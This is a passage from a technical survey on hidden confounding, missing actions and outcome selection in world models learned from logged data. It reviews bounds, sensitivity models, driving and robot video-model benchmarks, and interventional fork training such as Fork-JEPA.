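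These problems are very small. The door problem has one two-valued hidden variable and one decision, and in the tiger problem the tiger can be in only two places. The models were probability tables with 32 hidden states. *Using Confounded Data in Latent Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Gasse, Grasset and colleagues, 2023), the published version of this work, also used synthetic experiments. To apply the method to video, a network would have to find a suitable hidden state from images, and the proof assumes that the fit succeeds.

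### Planning with the worst or best case

Without trials, a cautious planner could choose the action with the best worst-case outcome. *Causal Imitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves a limit on this approach. If hidden variables confound both the rewards and the next states, and the demonstrator takes every action with nonzero probability, then in at least one world that fits the logs, every policy that lacks the hidden information does worse than the demonstrator.

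The door example shows why. The person who sees the light opens the door 54% + 24% = 78% of the time. In the worst world consistent with the logs, each button works only in the moments when that person pressed it. A colour-blind person can then do no better than always pressing A, which opens the door 54% of the time. Ruan and colleagues also give algorithms for cases in which only the rewards or only the next states are confounded. In those cases, a learner can sometimes be sure of matching the demonstrator.

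Li, Zhang and Bareinboim's *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds worst-case assumptions to deep Q-learning, which trains a network to estimate the long-term reward of each action. For the action in the log, its Causal DQN uses the recorded reward plus the estimated value of the next state, as usual. For every other action, it uses the lowest possible reward plus the value of the worst next state. Averaging the results over the logs gives a lower bound on each action's value.

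Causal DQN was tested on images from 12 Atari games. The demonstrator saw the whole screen, but the learner saw it partly masked. In Pong, for example, the mask hid the opponent. The demonstrator hit the ball towards the centre only when the opponent was stuck in a corner, so centre shots looked better in the logs than they are. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the demonstrator scores 1, Causal DQN averaged 1.04. Ordinary Q-learning scored 0.10 when it learned from the demonstrator's data and 0.13 when it learned from its own play on the masked screen. All methods had one million steps, but the version that learned from its own play usually began to improve only after about three million.

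This is a large improvement on image input, but it probably overstates how well the worst-case approach handles confounding. In Pong, the researchers masked areas the demonstrator watched but a player doesn't need in order to win. Their theorem assumes that the hidden variable is drawn afresh at every step, whereas an opponent's position carries over from one frame to the next. The lower bound also favours actions the demonstrator takes often, so some of the gain may come from imitation. The main comparison can't test this because it includes only versions of Q-learning, not a cloned policy.

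In the braking example, that preference leads to the wrong choice. The guaranteed minimum chance of avoiding a collision is 17.1% with braking and 81.2% without, mainly because the driver seldom brakes. A worst-case planner would therefore never brake and would collide 8% of the time. This is below the guaranteed maximum of 18.8% but far above the 1% it could have achieved.

Upper bounds suit a learner that can still run trials. In *Automatic Reward Shaping*, Li and colleagues use an upper bound on each state's value, φ(s), to direct exploration. Moving from state s to s′ earns an extra reward of φ(s′) − φ(s). Over an episode, these extra rewards cancel except for the terms from the first and last states, so even a loose bound doesn't change which policy is best, though it may slow learning.

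Ordinary value estimates from confounded logs can mislead the learner. In the paper's example of a walking robot, being stable has a value of 5.5 and being unstable 5.0. Estimates from an incompetent demonstrator's logs are −42 for stable and −23 for unstable, so using them as φ would penalise the robot for becoming stable.

Juliani and colleagues extend this approach to continuous control. Their method replaces probabilities with densities and the best possible next state with a good nearby one, so the result is no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound. They tested it on 18 versions of six simulated tasks, each with one or more measurements hidden. Relative to learning without shaping, the method's average score was 1.29 and its median 1.09. For the hopping robot without its thigh angle, the best score rose from 1,450 to 2,762, though runs varied widely. A network with memory and no shaping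 averaged 1.93, but its median was 0.89, because it did very well on a few tasks and poorly on many others. The researchers leave image input to future work.

### Limiting the confounder's strength

The bounds narrow if we assume that the hidden variable has only a limited influence on the demonstrator. Bruns-Smith (2022), in *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain*, uses a sensitivity model that expresses this limit as a number, Γ. Learning the hidden variable can change the odds of an action (its probability divided by the probability of not taking it) by at most a factor of Γ.

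The interventional distribution is then a reweighted version of the logged one:

p(y | h, do(a)) = w(y) · p(y | h, a)

Each weight w(y) must lie between p(a | h) + (1 − p(a | h))/Γ and p(a | h) + Γ(1 − p(a | h)), and the resulting probabilities must add up to 1. A linear program finds the highest and lowest values that these conditions allow. Γ = 1 means no confounding, and as Γ grows, the results approach the bounds from the start of this section. For the braking example, the collision rates are:

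| Γ | Braking imposed | Not braking imposed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.030–0.091 | 0.009–0.012 |
| 4 | 0.019–0.173 | 0.008–0.015 |
| 41 | 0.010–0.810 | 0.008–0.080 |
| No limit | 0.009–0.829 | 0.008–0.188 |

The true model requires Γ = 41, because seeing a pedestrian raises the driver's odds of braking from 0.18/0.82 to 0.9/0.1. Anyone who assumes a Γ of 5 or less will wrongly conclude from the resulting intervals that braking is more dangerous.

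The logs don't determine Γ. In *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025), policymakers choose a similar parameter based on their prior beliefs. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes an application to hospital sepsis treatment that used values between 1.4 and 2.5. Such values may suit doctors who base most of their decisions on recorded facts, but a robot operator's response to something off camera can be much stronger. If the operator closes the gripper exactly when the cup is between its fingers, and a single camera can't show whether the cup is there, no finite Γ is large enough.

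The bounds are again looser for sequences of decisions. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (2020) finds that estimates are almost always unreliable when a hidden variable can influence more than one decision, even if its strength is limited. According to the economics survey, policies in medical examples could be compared up to a Γ above 5 when one decision was confounded, but the results stopped being informative near a Γ of 1.5 when every decision was confounded.

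Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, nevertheless obtain useful bounds for processes that never end. Bruns-Smith attributes the difference to their assumption that the hidden variable does not depend on its past values, so the visible states alone follow fixed transition probabilities. If the hidden variable persists, the bounds become extremely loose. The assumption holds for the swamp cells in Huang and colleagues' maze but not for the water in a mug, which persists from one step to the next.

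Where the assumption holds, a world model has an advantage over estimating values directly. Experts can also set a limit on how much the hidden variable is assumed to change the outcomes, which tightens the bounds further. Bruns-Smith and Zhou (2023), in *Robust Fitted-Q-Evaluation and Iteration under Sequentially Exogenous Unobserved Confounders*, show that such bounds can also give a learner a head start on its own trials.

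### From bounds to images

Causal DQN takes images as input, but it bounds the long-term reward, not the content of the next image. Chen, Ruan and Zhang (2026), in *A Causal Bootstrap for Diverse Image Generation under Unobserved Confounding*, come closer to bounding predicted images. They train generators of still images in which a hidden variable influences both an attribute the user controls and the rest of the picture.

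The CAUVADE model represents the hidden variable as a set of clusters. An extra training term rewards uncertainty about which cluster an image belongs to. Training with different weights on this term produces models that fit the data about equally well but generate different images when someone sets the attribute.

In one test, a hidden variable affects both the digit in an image (0 or 1) and the background colour. When the digit is set to 1, the true probability of a blue background is 0.60, and the bounds are 0.42 and 0.88. Four versions of CAUVADE gave values from 0.54 to 0.83. In a test with photographs of faces, the bounds on one attribute were 0.14 and 0.67, but the four versions covered only 0.39 to 0.51. Chen and colleagues don't claim their method finds the full range.

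They also retrained an earlier causal image model from different random starting points, and its estimates for the digit 1 stayed close to 0.62. The data were consistent with any value from 0.42 to 0.88, so agreement among retrained models is no evidence that the logs identify an effect. The same caution applies to engineers who train several world models and measure uncertainty by how much they disagree.

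None of these methods bounds the future frames of an action-conditioned video model. Bounding the probability of one exact frame would be nearly useless, because almost any frame is very unlikely. Engineers could instead choose an event, such as a collision, count it in the logs, and check whether the model generates it at a rate within the bounds. But a model that learns the observational conditional perfectly always passes this check, because p(y | h, a) always lies within the one-step bounds. The confounded braking model, with its collision rates of 5% and 1%, would also pass.

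## Failures measured in video world models

A confounded model can pass every check against its own logs, so a convincing test has to go beyond them. Several recent studies give trained video models actions that demonstrators would rarely have taken, and most of the models do badly. Cars that should crash drive on safely, and robot arms complete tasks with commands that should fail. Three faults in the training data could explain this:

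- Missing actions: demonstrators rarely or never took the action at that history, so positivity fails or nearly fails.
- Selection on outcomes: recordings with some outcomes, such as crashes, are missing from the data.
- Hidden confounding: demonstrators had reasons for acting that the model's input doesn't show.

In principle, a test can tell these apart. The table describes a network that perfectly fits training data with only one of the faults.

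| Fault | New recordings of the same demonstrators, none removed | A familiar action, imposed |
|---|---|---|
| Missing actions | Accurate | Accurate |
| Selection on outcomes | Wrong | Wrong |
| Hidden confounding | Accurate | Wrong |

Missing actions cause errors only when someone tries an unfamiliar action. Real datasets usually have more than one fault, and training real networks also introduces errors.

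### Driving models that generate safe endings

*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (November 2026) tests whether models can generate a crash that is about to happen. It uses 100 dashcam recordings in which the camera car crashed, and starts predictions about 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.5 seconds before impact. Each model received one frame and the car's recorded trajectory, but no information about how other road users would move. People then judged whether the generated video contained a collision.

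Vista and GEM, two earlier driving models, rarely generated the crash from any starting point. The study's "neutral world model" usually generated it when started half a second before the crash. It was trained on 7,700 clips of routine city driving and 7,939 clips from accident videos, of which 6,194 show a crash. Its training loss also gave extra weight to the parts of the image that contain other road users.

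| Generated videos with a collision | Vista | GEM | Neutral model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 accident scenes, 0.5 seconds before impact | 9% | 12% | 86% |
| 50 uneventful clips from accident videos | 2% | 2% | 8% |
| 100 clips of routine city driving | 0–1% | 0–1% | 0–1% |

The second row shows that the neutral model hasn't simply learned to generate a crash whenever the picture looks like accident footage.

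When Vista and GEM avoided the crashes, the generated car most often departed from the trajectory it had been given, for example by stopping early. In other videos, the two vehicles moved at the same speed or the scene froze, so the gap never closed. These two patterns accounted for nearly two thirds of the scenes. In the remaining safe endings, the other road user changed course or vanished.

A car that leaves its given trajectory suggests that the model can't follow unusual actions, which would happen if its training data lacked them. A vanishing van looks more like a result of selection on outcomes, because the training data contain hardly any crashes. But hidden confounding could produce the same videos. Attentive drivers keep going when the way is clear, so a model trained on their recordings can learn to associate a steady trajectory with the other car moving away. This is more likely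 when the model is given only a single frame, because the driver could see the other car's speed but one frame doesn't show it.

The accident test can't separate these explanations. Its trajectories come from drivers who had their own reasons for continuing, or who hadn't noticed the danger. The neutral model also differs from Vista and GEM in training data, loss and network.

The trajectories may also contain evidence of the crash. Each clip has 25 frames, so one that starts half a second before impact almost certainly continues past it, and its recorded trajectory could include the sudden stop that the crash caused. A model trained on accident videos could learn to associate such stops with crashes.

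The study's planning tests avoid that problem. They use NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores planned trajectories in recorded traffic. The researchers chose 200 scenes in which two driving policies disagreed and only one of their trajectories succeeded. Each world model generated a video for both trajectories, and a formula scored the videos for safety, progress and comfort. Choosing the trajectory with the higher-scoring video gave an average NAVSIM score of 0.637 with Vista and 0.783 with the neutral model. A perfect choice would give 0.959. These tests come closer to imposing an action because NAVSIM scores both trajectories against the same recorded movements of other road users. Confounding would lower a model's score, but so would any other fault.

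In six outdoor trials, a pedestrian dummy crossed in front of a research van. At ten moments in each trial, Vista and the neutral model each chose whether to continue or brake, and the researchers counted the human driver's choice as correct. Before the crossing, Vista was right every time and the neutral model was right 90% of the time. Once the dummy had begun to cross, Vista was right only 30% of the time, while the neutral model was right every time. The neutral model made three mistakes, each time by braking slightly too early. Nobody carried out the rejected actions, so the trials show which model made better choices but not whether its predictions for those actions were accurate.

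### Missing crashes and added crashes

Selection on outcomes occurs when a crash happens but its recording doesn't reach the dataset. Crashes can also be rare in the logs because drivers prevent most of them, as in the braking example, where a complete log still gives the correct observational conditional. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* attributes the shortage of crashes partly to drivers and safety operators who resolve conflicts before they escalate. That is mainly a problem of missing actions, since the logs lack the trajectories that would have ended in a crash.

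If a recording's chance of inclusion depends only on its outcome, the effect is easy to calculate. Suppose a dataset includes collisions at r times the rate of other recordings. Then, for every action,

odds of a collision in the dataset = r × odds of a collision in the complete recordings

where the odds are the probability of a collision divided by the probability of no collision. The table applies this to the braking example.

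| Recordings in the dataset | Collisions after braking | Collisions after not braking |
|---|---|---|
| All | 5% | 1% |
| One collision in ten (r = 0.1) | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| No collisions (r = 0) | 0% | 0% |
| Collisions over-represented 50 times (r = 50) | 72% | 33% |
| Correct rates if someone imposes the action | 1% | 8% |

Because r is the same for both actions, this kind of selection can't reverse their ranking. It can still mislead a planner that weighs the risk of a collision against the time saved. When all the collisions are missing, both actions look perfectly safe, and the planner can compare them only on speed and comfort.

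Adding accident footage makes collisions much more common, but braking still looks more dangerous than not braking. The footage is still observational because nobody assigned those drivers their trajectories, so their hidden reasons for braking or continuing still affect the data.

The footage is also selected by outcome, since videos are added to accident collections because they ended in a crash. About 40% of the neutral model's original training clips show a crash, so the share of its generated videos that contain a collision does not estimate the real risk.

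Real accident footage won't follow the formula exactly. Some of it comes from drivers who continued towards a danger they hadn't noticed, so it includes actions that careful drivers avoid. It may also weaken the learned link between continuing and a clear road. The size of this effect depends on which accidents the collection contains, so there is no reason to expect the learned distribution to match the interventional one.

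### Adding random manoeuvres from a simulator

A simulator can supply dangerous actions that don't depend on a driver's reasons. For *ReSim*, Yang, Chitta and colleagues (2025) recorded 88,000 clips in the driving simulator CARLA, about half of them hazardous. In the hazardous clips, an expert program drives for one second, and then the car performs a randomly chosen manoeuvre for four seconds. It may turn, force its way into another lane, or, with its brakes disabled, accelerate towards the vehicle ahead. The training data also included 85,000 real clips with recorded trajectories and four million online driving clips without trajectories.

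Yang and colleagues trained the same network with and without the simulator clips, so their comparison is better controlled than the one between the neutral model and Vista.

| Test | Vista | ReSim without simulator clips | ReSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory error on 540 real clips (lower is better) | 1.89 | 1.18 | 0.86 |
| NAVSIM score on 300 scenes where one of two policies fails (higher is better) | 59.2 | 69.7 | 74.1 |

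For the trajectory test, another network estimated the car's path from the generated video. Its error on real video was 0.58, so ReSim's 0.86 is fairly close to the best measurable result. This test used the trajectories of ordinary drivers, but for unusual ones, 15 people compared videos from the three models, and ReSim received the most votes for both realism and following the trajectory.

In the NAVSIM test, each policy scored about 47 on its own. Averaging their trajectories gave 66.8, and always choosing the best one would have given 94.2. The simulator clips account for 4.4 of the 14.9 points by which ReSim beats Vista. The rest comes from other differences, such as the network, the training method and how videos are scored.

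The experiment shows that the simulator clips help, but the clips add unusual actions, crashes and random choice of actions together. Training another version on the same random manoeuvres without the crashes would show how much the crashes matter. Training one on equally varied manoeuvres, chosen by a program that reacts to something off camera, would show how much the random choice matters.

Random choice also doesn't remove all bias here. The simulator draws a manoeuvre at random, but the model's action input is the path the car took over the next four seconds. If the car hits a barrier, the path stops there, so the input partly reveals the outcome. V-JEPA 2-AC has the same consistency problem with measured hand movements. The real clips keep whatever confounding they had. Because simulated streets look different from real ones, a network could learn separate responses to the same action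 in the two settings.

### Robot commands outside the demonstrations

For robots in simulation, researchers can execute the same command they gave the model and compare the result with its prediction. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this in a test called WorldEcho, which has 1,750 action sequences for 50 tasks in RoboTwin, a simulator of two-armed robots. Some sequences repeat the demonstrator's actions. Others are off-expert, including slightly altered demonstrations, actions copied from a different starting state, actions chosen by a learned policy, and samples from the whole range of feasible movements.

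A network estimates the path of each gripper from the generated video and from the simulator's video. The main score is the average difference between the two paths in metres, with rotation differences converted to the same scale. A video in which the arm breaks up or disappears receives a fixed penalty.

All six models that had learned the tasks from expert demonstrations had higher errors on off-expert actions than on demonstrated ones, by 0.022 to 0.048 metres. This increase is large compared with the models' average errors over the whole test, which ranged from 0.031 to 0.099 metres. Training each model on a wider range of actions instead, with the same number of updates, lowered its average error by 19% to 48%.

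This is fairly strong evidence for missing actions. A gripper in free space moves as commanded, whether or not the grasp will succeed and whatever the operator knew about the object. Selection on outcomes and hidden confounding can therefore have little effect on this score, so the score is weak evidence about either. A model could place the gripper perfectly and still show it lifting a cup it had missed.

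Chen and colleagues found such an error when they used a world model to train a policy. In the simulator, the policy's actions failed to pick up a cup, but the model generated a video of the robot lifting it and pouring out the contents. In another task, two rounds of training on generated videos reduced a policy's success rate from 59% to 14%.

WorldSync, the proposed remedy, combines the wider range of actions with two extra training losses. One trains the model's internal features to predict the gripper's future position. The other uses pairs of recordings that start from the same observation but contain different actions. On ten tasks, the average error was 0.035 metres with expert demonstrations alone, 0.026 with the wider range of actions, and 0.019 with both losses added.

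WorldSync also produced better policies than CtrlWorld, one of the six models, which was trained on expert data. Final success rates on four real-robot tasks were 12 to 24 percentage points higher, but each rate comes from only 25 trials, so a 12-point difference is three trials. WorldSync was also trained on broader data, so the comparison doesn't show how much its additional losses helped the policies.

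In *MiraBench*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) evaluated task outcomes instead of gripper paths. They altered successful commands so that the task should fail, for example by weakening the grip, releasing the object early or overshooting it. AI models that interpret images then judged whether the generated video showed the expected failure.

The smaller version of DreamDojo preserved the failure in 49% of cases. After further training on demonstrations from a humanoid robot, nearly all of them successful, it preserved the failure in 23%, and its completion rate on normal tasks rose from 14% to 92%. The larger version preserved the failure in 13% of cases both before and after this training, while its completion rate rose from 18% to 92%.

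Selection on outcomes is a plausible cause, because robotics researchers commonly leave failed attempts out of their training data. But successful demonstrators also avoid weak grips and early releases, and the absence of those actions from the data could have the same effect. The fall from 49% to 23% is hard to interpret, because a model that seldom completes a normal task will sometimes show a failure for the wrong reason. MiraBench also infers from basic physics that the altered commands would fail, without running them.

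A cleaner test of selection would start with all attempts by one group of operators, including failures. Researchers would train one model on everything and another on an equally large set of successes, then test both on held-out attempts. Both training sets would contain confounding, so if the second model missed more failures, confounding alone couldn't explain the difference. To rule out missing actions as well, researchers would need to limit the test to actions that both training sets contain in similar situations.

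### Measuring dependence on the action

Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, describe models that generate plausible video but hardly respond to the action. Hansen and Wang detect this by shuffling the actions among clips and measuring how much the prediction error changes. If the error barely changes, the model is not using its action input.

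Researchers trained a 350-million-parameter model on recordings from 200 simulated games and control tasks. Its errors were concentrated in situations that the training data covered poorly. By collecting new data where the model was likely to fail, they could adapt it to an unseen environment with as few as 50 recorded trajectories. They conclude that hallucination is inherently a problem of data coverage.

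That conclusion is too broad if it includes every wrong prediction about an action, because good coverage doesn't prevent confounding, as Yu's coin example showed. The shuffling test can't detect confounding either. In the braking logs, the action is informative about the pedestrian, so shuffling the actions would greatly increase a confounded model's error. Shuffling wouldn't affect a model that correctly gave a 10% chance of a pedestrian after either action, at least in that part of its prediction, so the model would look the same as one that ignored the action.

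*CAER* (August 2026) uses a related comparison during training. Most of a video is background, so an ordinary loss spends most of its effort there. CAER's network predicts each clip with and without the action, and the size of the difference sets the weight of each image region:

weight of a region = difference in that region / average difference over all regions

The weights always average 1, so the method gives more weight to regions that respond to the action and less to the rest. Training omits the action from 10% of samples so that the network also learns to predict without it. The paper reports better image quality and control than with equal weights, on tasks ranging from robot manipulation to camera movement.

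This remedy addresses training error but does not fix the three faults in the data. If a demonstrator never varies the action, the comparison cannot be used to measure the action's effect. With hidden confounding, the weights could even make the network learn the wrong relationship faster. In the braking example, the part of the image where a pedestrian might appear would tend to receive a high weight, because the prediction there changes when the model is given braking as the action.

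### Video quality and decision quality

*Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (November 2026) isolates the effect of missing actions by controlling how often the demonstrator takes them. The tasks include kicking a ball in a gust of wind, pushing a block with a simulated arm, and pushing objects across a table in simulation and on real video. In each task, the demonstrator departs from a default action in 25%, 5% or 0.5% of clips. The main model is small (28 million parameters) so that the researchers could repeat each experiment with 20 random seeds.

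The researchers measure decisions by regret, which is 0 for the best available action and 1 on average for a random one. The standard model's average regret rose from 0.13 to 0.26 and then 0.69 as the unusual actions became rarer. Because the researchers changed the demonstrator's habits but kept the training method the same, missing actions are the most likely cause.

Better-looking videos did not lead to better decisions. For any one trained model, a standard measure of pixel accuracy was almost uncorrelated with regret (−0.03). In the simulated table task, the 22% of decisions with the highest pixel accuracy had an average regret of 0.49, compared with 0.26 for the others.

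The paper proposes a certificate to identify decisions that can be trusted. It compares the planner with each fixed action b:

certificate for b = predicted advantage over b − (model error × difference in support)

The difference in support is large when the planner's action or b was rare in the training data. A decision passes if the certificate is above a small negative tolerance for every b. In the table task, 22% of decisions passed. Their average regret was 0.06, compared with 0.38 for the rest.

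The best remedy depended on how rare the actions were. When demonstrators departed from the default in 5% of the table clips, regret fell from 0.25 to 0.14 after rare actions and those the planner favoured were given more weight. At 0.5%, reweighting made almost no difference because there were too few clips of the rare actions. Collecting 300 new clips of the missing actions reduced regret from 0.73 to 0.29, while 300 more clips from the same demonstrator reduced it only to 0.38.

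The certificate is useful when its identifiability assumption holds, but a confounded model can pass it. It estimates model error from held-out logs, so in the braking example the second term is zero for a model that has learned the observational conditional perfectly. That model predicts a 99% chance of avoiding a collision without braking and 95% with it. A planner that never brakes therefore passes, although braking is safer.

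### A test that would isolate hidden confounding

None of these studies isolates hidden confounding in a large video model. Rezende and colleagues came closest with their simulated maze, where a model that received only the agent's actions generated food too often. Researchers could run a similar test on a large model by hiding from it a cue that the demonstrator used.

Suppose a simulated pedestrian waits behind a parked van in 10% of scenes and steps out shortly after the driver has chosen whether to brake. The driver is a program, so the researchers control what it knows. The test has four steps:

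1. Record an informed driver that knows whether a pedestrian is waiting. It brakes 90% of the time if someone is there and 10% of the time otherwise.
2. Record an uninformed driver that brakes at random in 18% of scenes.
3. Train the same network separately on equal numbers of clips from each driver. Keep every recording, and don't give either model the cue.
4. Give both models new starting frames with each action, and count how often a pedestrian steps out in the generated videos. Impose the same actions in the simulator, with the pedestrian's presence drawn independently of the action, and compare the results.

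If the networks fit their data well, the counts should be:

| Videos in which a pedestrian steps out | Braking | Not braking |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator, action imposed | 10% | 10% |
| Model trained on the uninformed driver | 10% | 10% |
| Model trained on the informed driver | 50% | 1.2% |

Both training sets contain braking in 18% of clips and a pedestrian in 10%, and neither omits any recordings, so missing actions and selection on outcomes couldn't explain a gap between the models. With 200 generated videos per action, the standard error of a 10% rate is about two percentage points, so a gap of the expected size would be easy to detect.

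The researchers should count pedestrians instead of collisions. The informed driver's recordings would contain far fewer collisions than the uninformed driver's, so a difference in generated collisions could arise partly because one model had fewer collisions to learn from.

Two further checks would strengthen the result. The first is to have the informed driver brake for only half of the pedestrians while still braking in 18% of scenes overall. Its model should then generate a pedestrian in 28% of braking videos and 6% of the others. A gap that shrinks by this amount would be hard to explain by anything except the driver's hidden knowledge. The second is to add the cue to the model's input. The model's predictions about the pedestrian should then depend on the cue and no longer on the action.

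The simulator test would show whether a large video model learns a confounded relationship when the data contain one, but not how strong the confounding is in recordings of human operators. To measure that, researchers could have people operate a real robot with the help of an extra side camera, train a model without that camera's images, and compare its predictions with the results of randomly chosen commands on the same robot.

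## Collecting data by intervention

Randomly chosen commands provide the most reliable data for training a world model, as well as a good standard for testing one. Suppose software draws each action from probabilities that depend only on the history the model receives. Given that history, the action is independent of hidden factors u, such as an unseen pedestrian or the water in a mug, so p(u | h, a) = p(u | h), and the observational conditional equals the interventional distribution. Exchangeability, which logs can't confirm, therefore holds by design. Engineers also set the probabilities, so they can satisfy positivity by giving every action of interest a nonzero probability at every history. These probabilities can be unequal and vary with the history. For example, a car could brake in 90% of moments on one street and 20% on another, as long as the model's input shows which street it is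 on.

Choosing actions at random doesn't restore deleted crash recordings or make the measured movement equal to the commanded one. A robot moving at random will also rarely pick up a mug, so its logs will contain little data on what happens when a mug is in the air. ReSim avoids this in its simulator clips by letting an expert program drive first and randomising only the manoeuvre that follows.

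The main drawback of intervention is the safety risk. In the braking example, the collision rate is 1% if someone imposes braking and 8% if someone prevents it. With about 150 random trials of each action, the difference between the two rates would be three standard errors. Those trials would cause 13 or 14 collisions, while the logged driver would have about five in the same 300 moments.

### What one trial can be worth

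Yu's Theorem 5.6 shows that a single trial can provide information that no quantity of logs contains. It uses two worlds with one history and two actions, and the reward equals the outcome:

| Reward | Action 0 | Action 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First world | 1/2 | 1 |
| Second world | 1/2 | 0 |

The demonstrator always takes action 0, so both worlds produce the same logs. A learner that has only the logs must behave the same way in both. If it takes action 1 with probability p, its regret (the shortfall from the best possible reward) is (1 − p)/2 in the first world and p/2 in the second. The larger of these is at least 1/4, and equals 1/4 when p = 1/2. A policy that imitates the demonstrator has p = 0 and a worst-case regret of 1/2. One trial of action 1 identifies the world, and the learner can then have zero regret.

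One trial is enough when the outcomes involve no chance and only two worlds are possible. In Yu's confounded pair, however, a lamp's circuit starts a conveyor belt half the time, and pressing a button either starts the belt or does nothing. If someone presses the button at a random time and the belt stays still, the button does nothing. If the belt starts, both explanations remain possible. Ten such presses that all start the belt would nearly rule out a button that does nothing, because the lamp's circuit alone would start the belt all ten times with a probability of only 1 in 1,024.

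### Two actions from one restored state

A simulator can save its state, run one action, return to the saved state and run another. *Two Actions from One State* (Wu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to train Fork-JEPA, a version of LeWorldModel, and calls each pair of outcomes a fork.

Their theory assumes that, near a given state s, the outcome y depends linearly on the action:

y = f(s) + Ba + ε

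The demonstrator follows a rule based on features r(s) of the state, plus a deviation ζ that averages zero in every state:

a = −M r(s) + ζ

Proposition 1 measures how much N logged steps reveal about the effect of changing the action in a direction w. The amount is

Σₜ (wᵀζₜ)², with expected value N wᵀΣw

where Σ is the average covariance of the action at a fixed state. Only the deviations count. If the demonstrator never deviates in direction w, the amount is zero for any N. Wu and colleagues also prove a counterpart to Yu's theorem for predictions. If two worlds produce the same logs but respond differently to some action, every model trained on the logs has an average error of at least half that difference in one of them.

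Proposition 2 concerns forks. Subtracting the outcomes of actions a and a′ from the same state removes f(s):

y(a) − y(a′) = B(a − a′) + (ε − ε′)

Suppose a model uses a matrix B̂ in place of B. If the leftover noise averages zero and both branches start from the same state, the model's average squared error on these differences is the average of ‖(B̂ − B)(a − a′)‖² plus a constant. The error is lowest when B̂ agrees with B in every direction that the forks cover, and it does not depend on B̂ in other directions.

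A TwoRoom experiment is consistent with this. Each action is a block of five two-dimensional movements, so it has ten dimensions. When forks varied the block in only four of the ten directions, the model's predictions explained 64% of the variation in action effects along those four and 10% along the other six. When forks varied it in all ten directions, both figures were about 68%.

### How Fork-JEPA trains

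For each fork, Wu and colleagues restore a logged state and run the logged block of five steps. They then restore the state again and run a block that differs from the first in a random direction. The loss compares the predicted difference in features with the measured one:

fork loss = average of ‖(ĥ(a) − ĥ(a′)) − (h(a) − h(a′))‖²

Here h(a) is the encoding of the real outcome and ĥ(a) is the prediction. Training treats the measured difference as fixed, so the encoder can't lower this loss by changing the target.

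Correct differences are not enough for planning. Suppose the goal is at 0 and two actions lead to 0 and 1. A model that predicts −1 and 0 gets the difference right, but planning with it would select the wrong action. Fork-JEPA therefore keeps LeWorldModel's ordinary loss on the logs, which determines the predicted position after the logged action. It adds a "lookback" loss, which trains another network to recover the features before an action from the action and the features after it. This discourages the encoder from giving different states the same features. Planning uses neither the forks nor the lookback network.

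The tests used TwoRoom, Push-T and Cube, a task in which a simulated arm moves a cube. The logs held between 0.92 and 2.34 million steps. Wu and colleagues added 1,000 forks for TwoRoom and Cube and 2,000 for Push-T. Each fork takes ten steps, so the forks added 0.5% to the Cube data and about 1% to the others. The table shows the percentage of successful plans on 50 episodes, averaged over three training runs.

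| Training | TwoRoom | Push-T | Cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 86 | 92 | 66 |
| With lookback only | 100 | 82 | 72 |
| With forks only | 88 | 94 | 76 |
| Fork-JEPA (both) | 100 | 94 | 80 |

The largest gains over LeWorldModel are 14 percentage points, on TwoRoom and Cube. On TwoRoom, lookback alone produces the whole gain, although it uses no new data. The best evidence for the forks is on Cube, where they raise success by 10 points alone and by 8 when added to lookback. Training on Push-T took 60% longer than for LeWorldModel.

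Wu and colleagues also tested whether a linear readout could recover the physical effect of an action from the predicted features. R², averaged over five prediction depths, rose from −0.10 to 0.69 on TwoRoom, from 0.08 to 0.30 on Push-T, and from 0.00 to 0.06 on Cube. These gains are less impressive than they seem because, for the first block, a linear formula that used only the difference between the two actions and no image beat Fork-JEPA on all three tasks (0.93 against 0.79 on TwoRoom).

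Places where a wall blocks some movements are a better test, because an action's effect there depends on the state. Near walls, the formula's typical relative error was 0.48 and Fork-JEPA's was 0.14. LeWorldModel's was 0.99, but the readout's error was 0.93 even on LeWorldModel's encodings of the real outcomes, so the 0.99 is weak evidence about the quality of its predictions.

### Zones that the image does not show

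Another experiment used a square divided into four zones, each with its own matrix B, so the same command moved the agent differently in each zone. The image showed the agent but not the zones. The table gives the success rate for goals outside the agent's starting zone.

| Training | Success across zones |
|---|---|
| LeWorldModel, 2.0 million logged steps | 35% |
| LeWorldModel, 3.2 million logged steps | 38% |
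| With 1,024 forks, 2.0 million logged steps | 48% |
| With lookback, 2.0 million logged steps | 61% |
| Fork-JEPA, 2.0 million logged steps | 68% |

About 10,000 steps of forks helped far more than 1.2 million extra logged steps. We would expect this from Proposition 1 if the logged actions varied little at a fixed state. Lookback helped even more, probably because it made the agent's position easier to read from the features. The agent's position determines its zone, so the zones are not hidden confounders. Neither this experiment nor the three visual tasks tests whether forks correct hidden confounding.

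Wu and colleagues also compared forks, which are pairs of transitions from one state, with separate transitions. Planning success was nearly the same (68% with forks and 69% with separate transitions), but the error in the effect of actions in the worst zone was 0.28 with forks and 0.86 with separate transitions. They caution that this comparison of older models doesn't isolate the effect of pairing. Still, it suggests that a planner may get much of the benefit without restored states, which matters for real robots.

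### What restoring the state holds fixed

A restored state includes variables that the camera doesn't show. If the mug holds 200 millilitres of water in one branch, it holds 200 in the other, so the difference between the outcomes can't be due to the water level.

Resetting a simulator between pushes can greatly reduce the data needed. In the box-pushing example, hidden differences in weight leave a standard error of at least 0.04 after 10,000 random pushes at σ = 0.5. If the simulator restores the box to the same state and repeats the random noise, one pair of pushes gives the effect exactly.

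Forks can also show how often switching actions would help or harm, which separate random trials can't. A pair with the same hidden state and noise shows the outcome of each action in the same situation.

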